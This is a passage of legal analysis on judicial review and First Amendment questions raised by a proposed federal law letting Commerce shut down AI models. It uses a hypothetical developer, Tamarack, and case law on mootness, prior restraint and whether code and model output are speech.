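Federal courts decide only live disputes, so the expiry of an order can make a case moot and force the judge to dismiss it.

This could happen if the district court took 171 days, as the San Francisco court did in Anthropic's case. A suit filed on day 45 would then end on day 216, 81 days after the first final order expired. The losing side could wait until day 246 to appeal, by which time a second renewal might be in force.

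The exception for short disputes that are likely to recur dates from *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. ICC* (1911), which concerned a railroad order that had expired after two years. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a government contracts dispute, the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for full review, so a 90-day order is clearly short enough.

Tamarack's chance of facing the same treatment again would depend on the issue in dispute. If Commerce read "impending" to include a danger six months away, it would probably read the word that way in the next order. A mistake about which version of the model the testers used might never recur. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit considered an animal-rights group's request for an injunction after a city art show rejected its elephant sculpture. The court found the request moot because the show had closed and the facts were so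 unusual that the judges did not expect the dispute to come up again.

The bill bars Commerce from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts, which could hurt Tamarack here because government lawyers would argue that the dispute cannot recur. Tamarack could answer that it plans to release similar models and that Commerce would apply the same reading of the law to them.

The exception cannot help a developer whose provisional order lapses without a final order. It only lets a court continue a case over which it has jurisdiction, and section 8(k)(1) would have denied the court jurisdiction from the start.

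Commerce might also lift an order to avoid losing in court. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed an American from the No Fly List while his lawsuit was pending and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because the government had failed to show that it would not do the same thing to him again. Commerce would have to meet that burden if it lifted a shutdown order early, as it did with the June 2026 export order after 18 days.

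### Why speech would change the answer

Officials seized the vitamins in *Ewing* because of claims in a booklet. The Court could treat the case as a property dispute because the First Amendment did not protect advertising in 1950. When the government restricts protected speech, a hearing "at some stage" is not enough.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) began when a Baltimore theater owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Such a licensing rule is a prior restraint, meaning it stops speech before it reaches an audience.

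The justices held that a censor may hold up a film only for a short, fixed period. Within that time the censor must either approve the film or go to court. The censor must then prove that the Constitution does not protect the film, and the court must rule promptly. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about pictures that customs officers had seized, the Court read into the customs law a limit of 14 days for the government to start a court case and 60 days for the judge to finish it.

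The FRONTIER Act reverses most of this procedure because the developer has to go to court and show that the order was unlawful.

Later cases relaxed the requirements for rules that don't depend on what people want to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a group that wanted to hold rallies for marijuana legalization challenged the city's permit rules for large events in parks. The Court unanimously held that the city did not have to start a lawsuit each time it refused a permit, because the rules addressed crowding and damage and applied to every such event. The city still needed clear standards that a court could enforce.

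*City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004) concerned a Colorado town that licensed adult bookstores. The Supreme Court held that the bookstore was entitled to a prompt decision from a judge, not just the right to file a lawsuit. But it found Colorado's ordinary court procedures fast enough, as long as judges used their power to hurry urgent cases, because the license depended on neutral facts such as whether the owner had given false information. Both rulings rested on the assumption that the applicant could go to court.

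### Whether a model is speech

Courts have not settled whether AI models count as speech, and they may give different answers for training a model, publishing its weights and running it for customers.

The First Amendment claim is weakest for training, because a shutdown order stops a company from running an algorithm on thousands of chips but leaves everyone free to discuss it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with one another.

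Barthold (2026) relies instead on editorial control. In *AI + 1A*, he argues that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data and decides what its model should refuse to do, and that these choices are like those the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select posts. Developers could also cite a 1983 decision striking down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, which shows that limiting the means of producing speech can limit speech. But that tax applied only to the press, while a rule about dangerous training would apply regardless of the views the finished model expressed.

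The argument about weights starts with an encryption case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and federal officials told him he needed an export license. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that his source code, the version that programmers read, was speech. It also held that the export rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards, partly because they gave rejected applicants no meaningful access to a court. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it, so it is not binding precedent.

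The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is speech, in a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The Second Circuit went further in 2001, upholding an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than any idea it expressed.

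Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment does not protect model weights. A model may have trillions of weights, which nobody discusses one by one, and the weights instruct a machine, like the compiled code that the *Bernstein* ruling did not cover. This argument may be too broad, since a digital music file is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, and the law protects music. Researchers also study published weights and write about what they find. A court would probably take the Second Circuit's approach, giving the publication of weights some protection while letting the government regulate what the model can do.

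Serving a model to customers has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection, because customers receive words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando considered a lawsuit by a mother whose teenage son had killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were speech, as quoted by FIRE, a free-speech group that considers the decision a break with tradition. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the replies, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any appeals court ruled on the question.

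The users' right is the strongest argument for protection because it does not depend on whether a machine can be a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. EFF, a digital-rights group, adds that a chatbot's answer often reflects its user's instructions, so shutting the chatbot down also limits what the user can express. At a September 2026 panel transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that some of what developers do is expressive but that it would be wrong to treat everything as speech.

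That position fits current models well, because they can give users information, such as an explanation of a treaty, but can also take actions that aren't speech in the sense the First Amendment protects, such as breaking into a hospital's network.

In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a social media platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticized the distinction. If judges applied that distinction to AI, a model's refusals might receive more protection than its answers.

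Two other cases could help clarify whether a model's output is speech. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in 2026 to block a Minnesota law against tools that digitally undress people in photographs. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling on whether a model's output is speech would affect a federal shutdown order, although neither case concerns one.

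### What each answer means for the review clause

| What the order restricts | How soon a judge must rule | Who must go to court | The FRONTIER Act's bar on early review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only property | After a reasonable delay | The developer | Probably valid in most cases |
| Speech, for reasons unrelated to its content | Promptly, under ordinary court procedures | The developer | Vulnerable |
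| Speech, because of its content | Within days or weeks | The government | Probably invalid |

If a model is only property, *Mallen* and *Hodel* apply, and Commerce can usually make the developer wait.

If a model is speech but the order concerns what the software does, courts would probably ask whether the order serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used that test in the TikTok case after assuming speech was at stake. Commerce would not have to start the lawsuit, but *Thomas* and *Littleton* suggest that the developer must be able to go to court. A 45-day bar on most claims would be hard to defend unless judges read the exception for constitutional claims to cover speech claims against a particular order.

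Whether an order concerns content would depend partly on which danger Commerce cited. An escape from the developer's control or an unsupervised cyberattack is conduct. But the bill also covers models that help with weapons, and it excludes information already available elsewhere in similar form. To apply that provision, Commerce has to examine what the model tells people and whether they could have learned it elsewhere, which Tamarack would call regulation of content.

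The breadth of the order also matters. Suppose Commerce tells Tamarack to block every answer about modifying viruses. That order singles out a subject, so it looks more like censorship than a full shutdown does, and a judge could find its purpose more suspect. But a full shutdown also blocks answers about poetry, tax law and the president, so the judge could find its effect worse.

A court might uphold even a content-based order. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, although it recognized that the ban restricted speech because of its content. Step-by-step help with a biological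 weapon would be at least as easy to ban. Unlike the government in the *Progressive* case, though, Commerce could stop a model without first persuading a judge.

A court could not easily repair the FRONTIER Act by adding deadlines, as the Supreme Court did with the customs law in 1971. That law set no deadlines, while section 8(k)(1) expressly bars courts from stepping in before a final order. Congress could solve the problem by extending the exception to cover constitutional claims against "an order issued under this section". For orders based on a model's output to users, it could also require Commerce to file a case within a few days and prove the danger in court, with the model off in the meantime.

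The AI Kill Switch Act would do better on this point, because a developer can petition the D.C. Circuit on the first day and most of the incidents the Act covers involve a system's conduct. The Act sets no deadline for a ruling, but *Littleton* suggests that ordinary procedures are enough for a neutral rule if judges are willing to move quickly.

*Freedman* would apply more directly to a future licensing law. If Tamarack needed permission to publish a model's weights and courts treated publication as speech, the agency could not leave the application unanswered for a year. Congress would need to set a deadline for the agency to decide and guarantee a prompt court ruling after a refusal. If the agency could refuse because of the ideas a model might express, it would also have to start the court case rather than leave Tamarack to sue.
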